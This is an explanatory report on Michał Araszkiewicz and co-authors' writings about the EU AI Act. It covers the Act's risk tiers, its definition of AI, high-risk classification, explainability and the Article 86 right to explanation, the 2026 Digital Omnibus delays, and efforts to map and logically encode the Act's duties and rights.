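# Michał Araszkiewicz's writings on the EU AI Act and regulating AI

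## Araszkiewicz, his three texts on the AI Act, and the law they discuss

Michał Araszkiewicz is a legal theorist at the Jagiellonian University in Kraków, Poland, and a practising legal adviser. Between 2022 and 2024, he and two colleagues at the university, the computer scientist Grzegorz J. Nalepa and the legal theorist Radosław Pałosz, wrote three short texts on the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act. The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. It bans a few uses outright, attaches long lists of duties to others and leaves most alone. While most early commentators approached the Act from EU law or technology law, Araszkiewicz and his co-authors drew on legal theory to ask what kinds of norms it contains, and whether such norms can protect people's rights without stifling innovation.

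### Career and earlier work

Araszkiewicz took his doctorate in law in 2010 and is an assistant professor in Jagiellonian University's Department of Legal Theory. His staff page, *Michał Araszkiewicz, dr*, lists his subjects as legal argumentation, the interpretation of statutes, law-making, dispute resolution and theories of reasoning from cognitive science. He specialises in a field called AI and Law, much of which has little to do with regulating AI. Its researchers apply the tools of AI to law itself, by building formal models of legal reasoning and argument or writing legislation in a form that a computer can execute.

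The staff page lists 104 publications from 2009 to 2023, including work on software to help divorcing parents draw up a parenting plan and on a related system to support judges in divorce cases. With the computer scientist Tomasz Żurek, Araszkiewicz has modelled how lawyers interpret statutes and how one might detect contradictions and errors in legislation. Two of his older interests reappear in the texts on the AI Act. Since 2010 he has written on balancing, the method by which courts decide between conflicting legal principles, and in 2011 he co-wrote an article on the German legal theorist Robert Alexy. The AI Act texts use Alexy's account of balancing. Since 2018 Araszkiewicz has also written, partly with Nalepa, on explanations of what AI systems do.

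He had published on the regulation of AI before writing about the Act. He wrote a 2020 chapter with Nalepa on the legal responsibility of intelligent systems, and two chapters in a 2022 Polish book on insurance technology, one about AI in insurance and the other about ethics as a regulator of that industry.

Araszkiewicz has served for a decade on the executive committee of the International Association for Artificial Intelligence and Law (IAAIL), a non-profit that runs the field's biennial conference. According to IAAIL's *Past Executive Committees*, he was an ordinary member in 2016–2017 and 2018–2019, and Secretary-Treasurer in each term from 2020 to 2025. An undated IAAIL page introducing the next committee lists him in the same post. He also chaired the organisation of the 2014 conference of JURIX, a foundation for research on legal knowledge systems, according to IAAIL's *Michal Araszkiewicz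 (Secretary-Treasurer)* (2023).

He also practices law. According to Jagiellonian University's page, he is a legal adviser (*radca prawny*, one of the Polish legal professions) and has been a member of the council of the profession's regional chamber in Kraków since 2016. An undated Copernicus Festival biography, *Michał Araszkiewicz*, also lists him as a member of the council's presidium.

### The three texts

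The earliest of the three is a set of slides for a March 2022 seminar, *Explainability in the Artificial Intelligence Act*, in which Pałosz, Araszkiewicz and Nalepa discuss the European Commission's 2021 draft of the law (below, "the 2021 proposal"). They trace the idea of explainable AI through earlier EU policy papers, from a 2018 Commission communication to an expert group's 2019 ethics guidelines and a 2020 White Paper. They mainly ask whether the transparency required by the 2021 proposal includes explainability, by which they mean the ability to answer why a system acts as it does. The slides list criticisms of the draft in short phrases, mostly without giving the reasoning, and end with open questions, including whether ensuring explainability is necessary at all.

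Three months later, Araszkiewicz, Nalepa and Pałosz contributed *The Artificial Intelligence Act* to "Imagining the AI Landscape after the AI Act", a workshop held in Amsterdam on 13 June 2022 alongside a conference on hybrid human-artificial intelligence. This paper also discusses the 2021 proposal, which at that point had 85 articles in 12 titles, with nine annexes. Araszkiewicz and his co-authors ask what complete set of duties, rights, powers and other legal positions one can extract from the proposal, including those it only implies, but they do not draw up that set. They offer what they call "preliminary insights" and a "first step", and most of the paper explains why the task is worth doing and what would make it hard. Among other things, they hope to use the result to build a machine-readable model of the Act, an ambition typical of the AI and Law field.

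The third text, a commentary in the journal *Internet Policy Review* dated 17 December 2024, is the only one of the three about the law that the EU adopted. In *The Artificial Intelligence Act. Taking normative imbalances seriously*, Araszkiewicz, Nalepa and Pałosz (2024) doubt that the Act can fulfil its promise to support innovation while protecting fundamental rights. They think it relies too heavily on detailed rules and will probably produce "sub-optimal outcomes" unless the EU and its member states adopt further measures. They suggest some in a brief section that they call a general outline, including greater use of negotiation and mediation, a subject on which Araszkiewicz had already published.

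The text of the AI Act changed between 2022 and 2024. The adopted Act has a different definition of AI, different article numbers and new terms, such as "deployer" for what the 2021 proposal called the "user". It also contains mechanisms that the proposal lacked, including a requirement that certain deployers of high-risk systems assess the effect on fundamental rights. A criticism from 2022 may therefore concern a provision that no longer exists in that form, so each one has to be checked against the later wording.

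All three texts acknowledge support from a research project called Explainable Predictive Maintenance (XPM). Predictive maintenance means forecasting from sensor data when a machine will need repair. Many of the best forecasting models are black boxes, so the technician who has to act on an alarm cannot see why the model raised it. GEIST's *XPM project*, a page from Nalepa's research group, describes a plan to develop several kinds of explanation for such alarms and test them on electric vehicles, metro trains, a steel plant and wind farms. Universities and institutes in Sweden, Portugal, Poland and France took part in the project, which ran from March 2021 to February 2023. Nalepa led the Polish team, with Araszkiewicz as a co-investigator and Pałosz as a doctoral student. The expected results included a legal analysis of liability for AI systems and criteria for evaluating and certifying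 them.

This origin helps explain some of the emphasis. An engineer at a steel plant uses an explanation to help choose the right repair, while for someone whom an algorithm has turned down for a loan, it may be the only way to contest the decision. The 2022 slides focus more on the first situation and describe industry as the branch that seems best suited to regulation under the Act. The commentary, which appeared almost two years after the project's planned end, deals much more with the second, where fundamental rights are at stake.

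### The AI Act in outline

The European Commission, which proposed the law and now helps to enforce it, describes four levels of risk. The Act prohibits practices at the highest level because they threaten people's safety, livelihoods or rights. Examples are emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and social scoring, which rates people on their behaviour or character in ways that lead to unfair treatment. The 2021 proposal had four prohibitions and the adopted Act had eight. The Commission now counts nine, after a 2026 amendment added AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent.

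High-risk systems are the next level below the prohibitions. Companies may sell and use them only if the systems meet detailed requirements on matters such as risk management, data quality and human oversight. A system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to, such as a surgical robot, or because of its purpose, such as sorting job applications or scoring people for credit. The level below that requires disclosure. A chatbot's provider must make sure that people know they are dealing with a machine, and anyone who publishes a deepfake must generally label it. The Act adds no rules for the remaining systems, such as spam filters, which carry minimal or no risk. The Commission says these are the vast majority of AI systems in use in the EU.

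General-purpose AI models do not fit these risk levels, because the same model can be used in a harmless toy or a recruitment tool. The Act has separate rules for them, which were not in the 2021 proposal. Providers of these models have transparency and copyright duties, and those whose models may pose systemic risks must also assess and reduce those risks. Araszkiewicz and colleagues write in the commentary that "a similar set of requirements" to the high-risk one applies to general-purpose AI. That overstates the similarity, because the duties for models concern the model and its provider, while the high-risk requirements depend on what a finished system is for. The error has little effect on their argument, which is almost entirely about high-risk systems.

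Most duties fall on the provider, which is the company or body that develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer, who uses the system professionally, has fewer duties. The Act also binds importers, distributors and certain product manufacturers. According to *Article 2*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Act covers providers and deployers outside the EU if the output of their system "is used in the Union".

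National authorities and the AI Office, a unit of the European Commission, share enforcement. The Office oversees general-purpose models. National market surveillance authorities supervise most AI systems and can impose fines, which may be a share of a company's worldwide turnover. The Council of the European Union's *Artificial intelligence act* also lists three bodies that advise or assist: a board of member states' representatives, a scientific panel and a forum for interested parties.

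By early 2026, only nine of the 27 member states had officially designated their national authorities under the AI Act, according to *Building a centralised national AI authority*, a policy brief from the European think tank interface. Poland, where Araszkiewicz and his co-authors work, was planning a new commission with sole responsibility for market surveillance.

### From the 2021 proposal to the Digital Omnibus

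The European Commission published its draft, the *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, on 21 April 2021. It already contained the four levels of risk. The Council, made up of the member states' governments, settled its negotiating position in December 2022, and the European Parliament settled its own in June 2023. Both had to agree on the law, and they reached a deal on 9 December 2023. European Sources Online, a documentation service, dates Parliament's final vote to 13 March 2024 and the Council's to 21 May. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its rules were to start applying in stages over the following three years.

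By 2025 preparations were behind that schedule. The national authorities were late, and so were the harmonised standards, the European technical standards that companies can follow to show that a high-risk system meets the requirements. The Commission proposed an amendment, the Digital Omnibus, in November 2025. Parliament and the Council adopted it the following summer, and it has been in force since 27 July 2026. The Official Journal text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gives the delays as the reason for moving the high-risk dates and warns that keeping the old dates risked a significant rise in costs.

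| Rules | Original start | Start after the Digital Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| First eight prohibitions | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Disclosure duties, such as those for chatbots | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged, with extra time until 2 December 2026 for marking the output of generators already on the market |
| Prohibition of AI for non-consensual sexual images and child sexual abuse material | Not in the original Act | 2 December 2026 |
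| High-risk systems by purpose (Annex III), such as recruitment software | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems by product (Annex I), such as AI in lifts or toys | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

When Araszkiewicz and his co-authors wrote the commentary in December 2024, they expected the Act to apply generally from August 2026. They judged the Act mainly on its high-risk requirements, which they regard as its core. Because of the postponement, those requirements do not yet bind anyone. The commentary's remarks about companies doing more than the law asks, or working to keep their systems out of the high-risk class, are therefore forecasts that cannot yet be checked against how authorities and courts apply the requirements.

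A high-risk system already on the market when the requirements start to apply comes under them only if its design changes significantly afterwards. But providers and deployers of high-risk systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

The Digital Omnibus also affects the industrial setting from which the three texts came. It removes machinery from the products to which the AI Act's high-risk requirements apply directly. The Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the EU's separate law on machinery, to apply by 2 August 2028. If an AI system in a steel plant counts as high-risk because it is a safety component of a machine, its maker's detailed duties will be in that law instead of the AI Act.

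## What counts as AI, what counts as high-risk, and whether the Act requires explanations

A company whose software predicts machine breakdowns needs to know whether the AI Act covers that software and, if so, which provisions apply. In their March 2022 presentation, Pałosz and colleagues doubted that the 2021 proposal settled such questions well. Only the slides survive, so readers have to infer some of the reasoning.

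### The definition of an AI system

The 2021 proposal defined AI as software that was made with at least one technique listed in its Annex I and could produce outputs such as predictions or decisions for human-defined objectives. The list had three groups: machine learning, logic- and knowledge-based approaches, and statistical approaches. Araszkiewicz and his co-authors asked whether AI was then "just any software". The third group shows why they might have worried. A spreadsheet that fits a trend line to last year's sales uses a statistical method to make a prediction, so the definition, read literally, covered it.

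The adopted Act has no such list. Article 3(1) describes what an AI system does, in seven elements. The last column below follows the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), which do not bind the courts.

| Adopted Act | 2021 proposal | What the element excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-based system | Software | Almost nothing: even biological computers count |
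| Designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy | No equivalent | Systems that work only under full manual control |
| May adapt after deployment | No equivalent | Nothing, because "may" makes it optional |
| Explicit or implicit objectives | Human-defined objectives | Little: goals that arise from training data count too |
| Infers from its input how to generate outputs | Made with a listed technique | Most of the software outside the definition |
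| Outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions | The same four examples | Little |
| Outputs can influence physical or virtual environments | Outputs influence the environments they interact with | Little |

Whether a system counts as AI therefore depends almost entirely on inference. A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles, links inference to machine learning and to logic- and knowledge-based approaches. It does not mention statistical approaches, and it excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people.

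The European Commission places four kinds of software outside the Act's definition of AI. They include basic data processing, such as database queries and ordinary spreadsheets; classical heuristics, such as a chess program that scores positions by a fixed formula; and simple prediction, such as forecasting tomorrow's temperature from last week's average.

Excluding the fourth kind, tools for mathematical optimisation, is harder to justify. The Commission concedes that these models can infer, but argues that they do not go beyond basic data processing, and it treats many years of established use as a sign of this. The passage mentions linear and logistic regression, and could be read as excluding either regression itself or only software that speeds it up. Lenders have long used logistic regression to score borrowers, and credit scoring is on the Act's high-risk list, so the choice of reading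 affects whether these scoring systems count as high-risk AI.

The spreadsheet is now outside the Act, but the boundary is still hard to apply. In *Self-Service or Not?*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2025) studied 78 employees of one large company as they classified AI systems with an online questionnaire. The researchers watched 11 of the employees at work and found that these employees often could not tell whether their own system met the definition. The data were collected before the Commission first published its guidelines in February 2025. Schnitzer and colleagues think the guidelines helped, but point out that some systems are excluded for their "limited capacity" to analyse patterns, with no definition of how limited that capacity must be.

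### Two routes into the high-risk category

Article 6(1) sets two conditions for the product route into the high-risk category. The system must be a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by EU product laws listed in Annex I of the adopted Act (a different list from the proposal's Annex I). That product must also require a conformity assessment by an outside body. The slides join these conditions with "or", which makes the category look much larger than it is.

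The second route is Annex III, which lists particular uses of AI in eight areas, including education and employment. One listed use is deciding who gets into a university. A provider can avoid high-risk classification under this route, but not under the product route, by showing that its system poses no significant risk.

Articles 9 to 15 contain the main requirements for high-risk systems:

- **Article 9:** The provider runs a risk management process that identifies risks and reduces them where possible.
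- **Article 10:** The data must suit the purpose. The 2021 proposal demanded data "free of errors and complete"; the adopted text asks for this only as far as possible.
- **Article 11:** Technical documentation must show that the system complies.
- **Article 12:** The system records events automatically, so that people can trace what it did.
- **Article 13:** Deployers must receive enough information to interpret the output and use it properly.
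- **Article 14:** The design must let people oversee the system.
- **Article 15:** The system needs an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

### Why a pyramid does not show which rules apply

The European Commission draws its four risk levels as a pyramid. Gil Gasiola, in *Rebuilding the pyramid* (2025), argues that this picture misleads anyone who wants to find the rules for a particular system. He replaces it with a series of yes-or-no questions, which run roughly as follows:

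1. Does Article 5 list the practice as prohibited? If not, go to question 3.
2. Does an exception apply? If not, the practice is illegal. Some exceptions allow a use that remains very risky because its benefits outweigh the risk, such as emotion recognition at work for medical reasons. Gil Gasiola classes these systems as high-risk straight away. Other exceptions only mark the edge of the prohibition, and those systems go on to question 3.
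3. Does the system meet both conditions of the product route? If so, it is high-risk.
4. If not, does Annex III list its use? If not, it is a minimal-risk system.
5. If Annex III does list it, does it pose a significant risk? If so, it is high-risk. If not, the provider must still document that assessment and register the system.

The pyramid has no place for the systems that leave at the last step, which have some duties but not the full set. It has a "limited risk" level for chatbots and deepfakes, but Gil Gasiola says this is not a risk level. The disclosure duties in Article 50 depend on what a system does, and they apply alongside any other classification. A chatbot that interviews job applicants can be high-risk and also have to tell them that it is a machine, so assigning it to a single level of the pyramid would miss some of its duties.

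The Act does not say where excepted practices belong, and putting them directly in the high-risk category is Gil Gasiola's own proposal. His diagram also omits the distinction, now very important, between product laws in Section A and Section B of Annex I. The high-risk requirements do not apply directly to Section B products, so two systems in his high-risk category can be subject to different rules. The Digital Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B.

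### An example: predicting when a machine will fail

This invented example resembles the cases in the research project behind the slides. A steel plant buys a system that reads the sensors on a press and predicts when a part will fail. If the system only sounds an alarm at a temperature set by an engineer, it is basic data processing. If it predicts that every bearing will last as long as the past average, it is a simple prediction system. But if it has learned from earlier breakdowns which patterns come before a failure, it is an AI system under Article 3(1).

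At first the plant uses the system only to schedule repairs. Article 5 does not prohibit this, and Annex III does not list factory maintenance. The remaining question is whether the system is a safety component of the press.

Under the European Union's 2026 amendment to the definition, a component has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety. Systems used solely for purposes such as performance optimisation or convenience, with no bearing on safety, do not qualify, and a scheduling tool would normally be one of these. However, a system whose failure would endanger health and safety always counts as a safety component. If the plant stopped its regular inspections because it trusted the predictions, and a missed warning could then injure the operator, the system might be a safety component even though its maker sells it as a way to save money.

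Next, the maker sells a version that halts the press when it predicts a dangerous failure. This version is meant to prevent injuries, so it is a safety component. If the press also needs an outside assessment, the system is high-risk. But machinery is now in Section B, so the maker's detailed duties will come from the machinery law instead of Articles 9 to 15. Those duties will apply from 2 August 2028 at the latest.

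The same model in a lift would be treated differently, because lifts are still in Section A. From that same date, the maker would, for instance, have to show that its training data suited those lifts, build in logs, and build in a way for people to oversee the automatic stop.

Trade unionists have criticised the treatment of machinery. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) write that the machinery law has no equivalent AI-specific duties yet, and that technical standards cannot fill the gap because they cannot create protections that legislation does not guarantee. They are right about the current law. But the direct requirements for lifts and other Section A products do not start until August 2028 either, so for now the move does not leave machinery with less protection than those products. Workers would lose out if the Commission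 missed its deadline or wrote weaker requirements, though the amendment requires a level of protection "consistent with" the AI Act.

Manufacturers should benefit from having a single procedure. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that a manufacturer should not have to assess its AI component under one law and the complete machine under another. Classification may still be difficult, though. In the study by Schnitzer and colleagues, 21 of the 67 people who used the questionnaire unobserved had trouble with particular questions, and nine of them named the one about product laws and outside assessment. The researchers also found that the AI Act and the machinery law define "safety component" differently. The Digital Omnibus rewrote the AI Act's definition but not the machinery law's.

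### The five "main flaws"

On one slide, Pałosz and colleagues listed five "main flaws" of the 2021 proposal. They thought it focused too much on risk management, constrained development, was neutral between types of AI, treated AI as a source of problems instead of a tool, and did not distinguish between branches of use.

The EU has done most about the last of these. The Digital Omnibus moves machinery and also tells the Commission to identify by August 2027 where other product laws already give equal protection, so that it can limit the AI Act's overlapping duties. The presenters thought industry was the branch best suited to the Act, yet it is the one getting separate treatment. By contrast, a recruitment tool and a system that helps judges interpret the law, both Annex III uses, must still meet the same requirements in Articles 9 to 15.

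The adopted Act partly addresses the complaint about neutrality with separate rules for general-purpose models, and the Digital Omnibus adds a list of AI technologies, from expert systems to AI agents. But that list only helps establish which technologies an outside assessor is competent to check, and does not change the requirements the systems must meet. Neutrality also has an advantage that the slides do not mention. As Gil Gasiola points out about the prohibitions, a rule that describes a use instead of a technology will still cover systems that nobody has invented yet.

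The adopted Act still centres on risk management, so the first flaw, if it is one, remains. The complaint that the proposal treated AI as a source of problems is hard to test because it is partly about attitude. The steel plant example gives it some support. A good failure predictor prevents injuries, but Article 9 requires its maker to assess only the risks it creates, not the risk of doing without it. However, the Act requires the Commission to consider a system's benefits when deciding whether to add a use to Annex III.

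The Digital Omnibus gives companies more time, simpler paperwork for smaller firms and more chances to test high-risk systems in real conditions. The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks the EU has mainly gained time for itself. That is close to the truth for a company whose system is still subject to Articles 9 to 15, because the substance of those articles has hardly changed, but it is less true for a company whose product no longer counts as a safety component.

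### Transparency, interpretability and explainability

Pałosz and colleagues noticed that the 2021 proposal used "transparency" in two senses. In Article 13 it meant that users of a high-risk system could interpret its output and use it appropriately. In draft Article 52, now Article 50, it meant telling people they were dealing with a machine, or that a picture was a deepfake.

They thought neither was the same as explainability. The Article 13 sense was close to what they called interpretability. In the steel plant, a technician who sees "0.9" on the screen can interpret it if the instructions define it as a 90% chance of failure within a week. An explanation would also include why the system predicts a failure, for instance because one bearing has begun to vibrate unusually.

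The slides leave open whether transparency in the Act includes explainability. The adopted text suggests that it mostly does not. Article 13 requires the instructions to describe a system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable", so providers do not have to build in that ability.

Later researchers have kept similar distinctions. Hummel, Stenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation*, note that researchers in explainable AI (XAI) often use the three terms interchangeably, while the Act uses "transparency" for a wide range of information. They studied software that predicts how long patients will stay in intensive care, to help staff decide who can move to another ward. Its developers added explanations because staff had to trust it. The researchers observe that the Act regulates the companies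 and institutions that provide or deploy such a system and pays little attention to the needs of the clinicians who use it. They think explanations can help with the duties on transparency and human oversight but cannot meet all of the Act's requirements alone.

Pałosz and colleagues also gave trust as their reason for wanting explanations. They described building trust as a continuing process with three parts: expectations about how the other party will normally behave, standards for judging both the behaviour and the expectations, and liability rules for when someone breaks the trust. They do not say in the slides how explanations support each part, but the steel plant example shows how they might. The technician can use the reasons for an alarm to check whether it fits what is known about the machine. After an accident, the reasons help to show whether the model, the sensor or the person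 who ignored the warning was at fault. For the second part, the AI Act supplies many standards, but it leaves compensation claims to other laws.

### The right to an explanation in Article 86

The adopted Act contains a right to explanation that the 2021 proposal lacked. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, a person affected by a deployer's decision can demand "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The decision must be based on a high-risk system's output and have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

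This partly provides what Araszkiewicz and his co-authors found missing, but for different people. Article 86 covers only systems on the Annex III list, except those used in critical infrastructure. It gives the technician at the press no right to an explanation. A machine operator might have that right if the plant used the same sensor data to judge how well people worked and dismissed the operator as a result, because Annex III lists the evaluation of workers.

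The right also concerns the decision, which is not quite the same as the model's output. A bank could say that a credit score counted heavily against an applicant, and that the applicant's income was too low, without saying why the model produced that score. The courts would have to decide whether this is "meaningful". If they require more, the bank may be unable to provide it, because Article 13 does not guarantee that its supplier built a system whose outputs can be explained.

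According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, the right to an explanation applies from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus kept that date but postponed to December 2027 the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk. Until then, a bank could argue that none of its systems is legally high-risk, so nobody can use the right. Even after that, the exemption for systems already on the market seems to cover the duty to explain. Read literally, it would let a bank refuse an explanation for as long as it kept using an old credit-scoring system without significantly changing its design.

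## Mapping the duties, rights and powers that the Act creates

Article 86 gives an affected person the right to obtain an explanation from the deployer. Any lawyer would infer that the deployer has a duty to explain, although the article does not state it. In their June 2022 workshop paper, Araszkiewicz and colleagues propose drawing such inferences systematically for the whole AI Act. They use the term "normative positions" for the resulting duties, rights, powers and similar legal standings.

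### Hohfeld's eight concepts

The method goes back to the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld, who from 1913 separated eight legal concepts that lawyers tended to confuse and arranged them in pairs. If one party holds the first position in a pair, the other party holds the second. The 2022 paper gives no examples of the pairs, so the examples below apply them to the adopted Act.

| Pair | Meaning | Example from the AI Act |
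|---|---|---|
| Right and duty | One party can require something of another, who must do it | A rejected loan applicant has a right to an explanation, and the bank has a duty to give it |
| Privilege and no-right | One party is free to do something, and the other cannot demand that it refrain | A company may sell a spam filter without a risk management process, and its customers have no right under the Act to stop it |
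| Power and liability | One party can change the other's legal position | A national authority can withdraw the authorisation of a notified body, an organisation that checks high-risk systems, and the body is liable to lose it |
| Immunity and disability | One party is safe from such a change, because the other lacks the power to make it | The European Commission can add uses to Annex III only within its eight areas, so a company that sells crop-planning software is immune from such an addition |

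"Liability" here means exposure to a change in one's legal position, which need not involve paying damages.

In *Normative Positions*, the computer scientist Marek Sergot writes the first pair as Right(x, y, F) ↔ Duty(y, x, F). This means that x has a right against y that y do F exactly when y owes x a duty to do F. A privilege is the absence of a contrary duty, or Privilege(x, y, F) ↔ ¬Duty(x, y, not-F). A computer can use such equivalences to derive positions that the legislator never wrote down.

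Araszkiewicz and his co-authors take five theses from the research that followed Hohfeld:

1. The concepts are logically connected, so one can infer unstated positions from stated ones.
2. Legal wording is often ambiguous between concepts. "May", for instance, can express a freedom or a power.
3. One can analyse positions more or less finely.
4. Powers lead to especially complex positions, because using a power creates or removes other positions.
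5. One comes to understand a position by working out how it relates to others.

### Where the figure of 255 comes from

The paper traces 255 distinct relations to the work of two logicians, Stig Kanger and Lars Lindahl. The number is correct, but it comes from a later refinement of their work. According to Sergot, Kanger found 26 possible relations between two parties regarding one state of affairs, and Lindahl found 35, or 127 if one also considers how the two parties' actions combine.

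An example from the AI Act shows how the combinations are counted. Suppose a high-risk system reaches a customer with instructions. The provider alone may have caused this, or the importer alone, or both, or neither. The same four possibilities apply if the instructions are missing. The law can permit or forbid each of these eight outcomes, which makes 2⁸ = 256 combinations. One combination forbids all eight, so nobody could comply with it, and 255 remain. Lindahl treated the two "neither" outcomes as one, which left seven outcomes and 2⁷ − 1 = 127 combinations.

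None of these relations includes a power in Hohfeld's sense. Sergot lists this as a shortcoming of the theory, along with its failure to represent whom a duty is owed to. Both gaps matter for the AI Act, which gives authorities many powers and often doesn't make clear who can insist that a duty be performed. Adding a third party or a second state of affairs multiplies the possibilities, and Sergot concludes that looking for a fixed set of basic types is pointless. A map of the Act could therefore be complete only at a chosen level of detail.

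### What the text settles in advance

Araszkiewicz and his co-authors begin with the legal positions that can be extracted from the Act's text "on an abstract level", before any particular case arises. This would require an ontology, a structured vocabulary of the parties, the objects they deal with and the actions they can take. They suggest using existing ontologies of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, as a benchmark. The map would cover obligations, mainly those of providers of high-risk AI systems; the powers of member states, authorities and notified bodies; and rights, particularly those of people affected by automated decisions.

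Some legal positions are clear from the Act's text with little interpretation. For example, a provider must keep a high-risk system's technical documentation available to the authorities for ten years after putting the system on the market. But Article 14 requires human oversight in proportion to a system's risks, autonomy and context. Whether one recruiter glancing at a list of rejected applicants is enough oversight depends on the case, and deciding may require weighing competing values.

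Other duties refer to technical standards that did not exist in 2022. Araszkiewicz and his co-authors call these duties "meta-level" because someone still has to write the standards, and the standards must meet requirements too. Article 15, for example, requires an appropriate level of accuracy, and a standard could specify how to measure it.

The paper describes such duties as requiring conformity with the standards, which is slightly too strong, because a provider may meet the Act's requirements in some other way. But if it follows a harmonised standard, the law presumes that it complies, and an authority that disagrees has to show why. The standard therefore affects what the provider must prove without changing the duty. Anyone mapping the Act would have to record this effect and update the map whenever a new standard appeared.

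### The duty to supply instructions for use

The paper's main example is the provision that high-risk systems must come with instructions. Araszkiewicz and his co-authors cite it as Article 15(2) of the 2021 proposal, but the sentence they quote is Article 13(2). The adopted Act keeps it there and replaces "users" with "deployers". They count four features of the instructions and three relations between the instructions and the user. Adding the parties and the action gives the following breakdown:

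| Element | Content |
|---|---|
| Bearer of the duty | The provider |
| Beneficiary | The deployer |
| Action | Supply instructions with the system, in digital or other form |
| Qualities of the information | Concise, complete, correct and clear |
| Relations to the deployer | Relevant, accessible and comprehensible |

The provision does not specify who bears the duty. One has to read it with Article 16, which makes the provider responsible for ensuring that the system meets the requirements.

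The distinction between qualities and relations affects how one would test compliance. In logical notation, Correct(i) depends only on the instructions i, while Comprehensible(i, d) also depends on the deployer d. A bank's statistician may understand a table of error rates, but a shop manager who has bought software for sorting job applications may not. A recital in the adopted Act refers to the "foreseeable knowledge" of the target deployers, so providers probably have to write for a typical customer. The qualities can also conflict, since complete instructions for a complicated system are unlikely to be concise.

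Sergot describes two ways of deciding who holds the right that matches this duty. One is to ask who benefits, which here points to the deployer. The other is to ask who can take legal action if the bearer fails to perform the duty. Under the AI Act, that is mainly the market surveillance authority, which can order the provider to correct the problem and can impose a fine. The deployer can complain to the authority, as can anyone else with grounds to suspect an infringement, but the Act does not give the deployer a claim against the provider, though the sales contract may.

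The instructions also affect the deployer's duties, because Article 26 requires deployers to follow them when using a high-risk system. If the provider of a recruitment tool writes in the instructions that a person must review every rejection, the deployer has to arrange those reviews. In Hohfeld's terms, the provider has a power over the deployer, although neither article calls it one. This power is a good example of the implicit positions that the 2022 paper's programme could uncover, though the paper does not discuss it.

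### Encoding the AI Act in logic

In *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act*, Lawniczak and Benzmüller (2025) examined which kinds of logic a computer model of the adopted Act would need. They found that "shall" usually expresses an obligation, "shall not" a prohibition, and "may" or "is empowered to" a permission. They also found duties that belong to particular parties, references to what a party believes, time conditions, exceptions and vague expressions.

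Some duties arise only when someone has failed to perform another duty. A provider must ensure that its high-risk system complies with the Act, and if it has reason to think the system does not, Article 20 requires it to correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system. The standard logic of obligation leads to inconsistencies there, so Lawniczak and Benzmüller used one that separates ideal obligations from actual ones. They encoded part of Article 5 and some examples of duties that arise from a breach. Their software could prove conclusions that followed from the rules and find counterexamples to some that did not.

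But the code they print for social scoring covers only systems used by public authorities or on their behalf. That condition comes from the 2021 proposal and is absent from the adopted text, which they quote beside the code. The software applies this outdated rule correctly, so it could not conclude that the Act prohibits social scoring by a private company.

Assigning duties to particular parties, which any Hohfeldian map requires, proved harder. Lawniczak and Benzmüller tried a logic designed for this purpose, but their software could not confirm that the logic was consistent. They then built two extensions of the logic that had worked for Article 20. The first handled duties that follow from a breach, but it could assign duties only to a general type such as "provider" and could not single out some providers. The second could make such distinctions but handled duties that follow from a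 breach poorly. They had not yet run experiments on beliefs, time, exceptions or vagueness.

Their reading of "is empowered to" as a permission also leaves out the power to change legal duties. When the Commission adds a use to Annex III, it changes the duties of every provider whose system has that use. Permission alone would not have this effect. Sergot distinguishes the two with the example of a person who has the legal power to marry a couple but does not have permission to use it.

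### Two experiments on data protection law

Araszkiewicz has since co-written two papers on using language models to turn legislation into executable rules. Both concern the GDPR rather than the AI Act, but the AI Act has similar cross-references, exceptions and open-textured terms, whose scope must be settled case by case.

In *Can Legislation Be Made Machine-Readable in PROLEG?*, Zin, Wehnert and colleagues (2026) used a customised version of ChatGPT to translate Article 6 of the GDPR into PROLEG, a programming language for legal rules and their exceptions. Article 6 sets out when an organisation may lawfully process personal data. The researchers gave ChatGPT one fixed prompt, with instructions to find related provisions, write if-then rules and turn them into a program. Lawyers and PROLEG specialists reviewed the results, and the team ran the approved rules on test cases. In one case,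 a person withdrew consent but a financial institution intended to keep using the data, and the program classified this as unlawful.

The lawyers found that some of the model's draft rules had an inconsistent structure. The ability to prove consent was part of the main rule, but the ability to withdraw it was in a sub-rule. Other errors misstated the law. In the model's version, consent is not freely given if a company makes it a condition for a service that does not need the data. Under the GDPR, this is one consideration among others, and the lawyers regard it as a matter of degree. The drafts also left out relevant provisions on automated decisions and international data transfers.

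One of the reported errors is debatable. The lawyers objected that the model had limited "vital interests" to life and physical integrity, when the term might also include private property. But a recital in the GDPR describes a vital interest as one essential for someone's life, so the narrower reading is at least defensible. This suggests that experts may sometimes disagree about whether an encoding is faithful. Zin and colleagues did not calculate a success rate.

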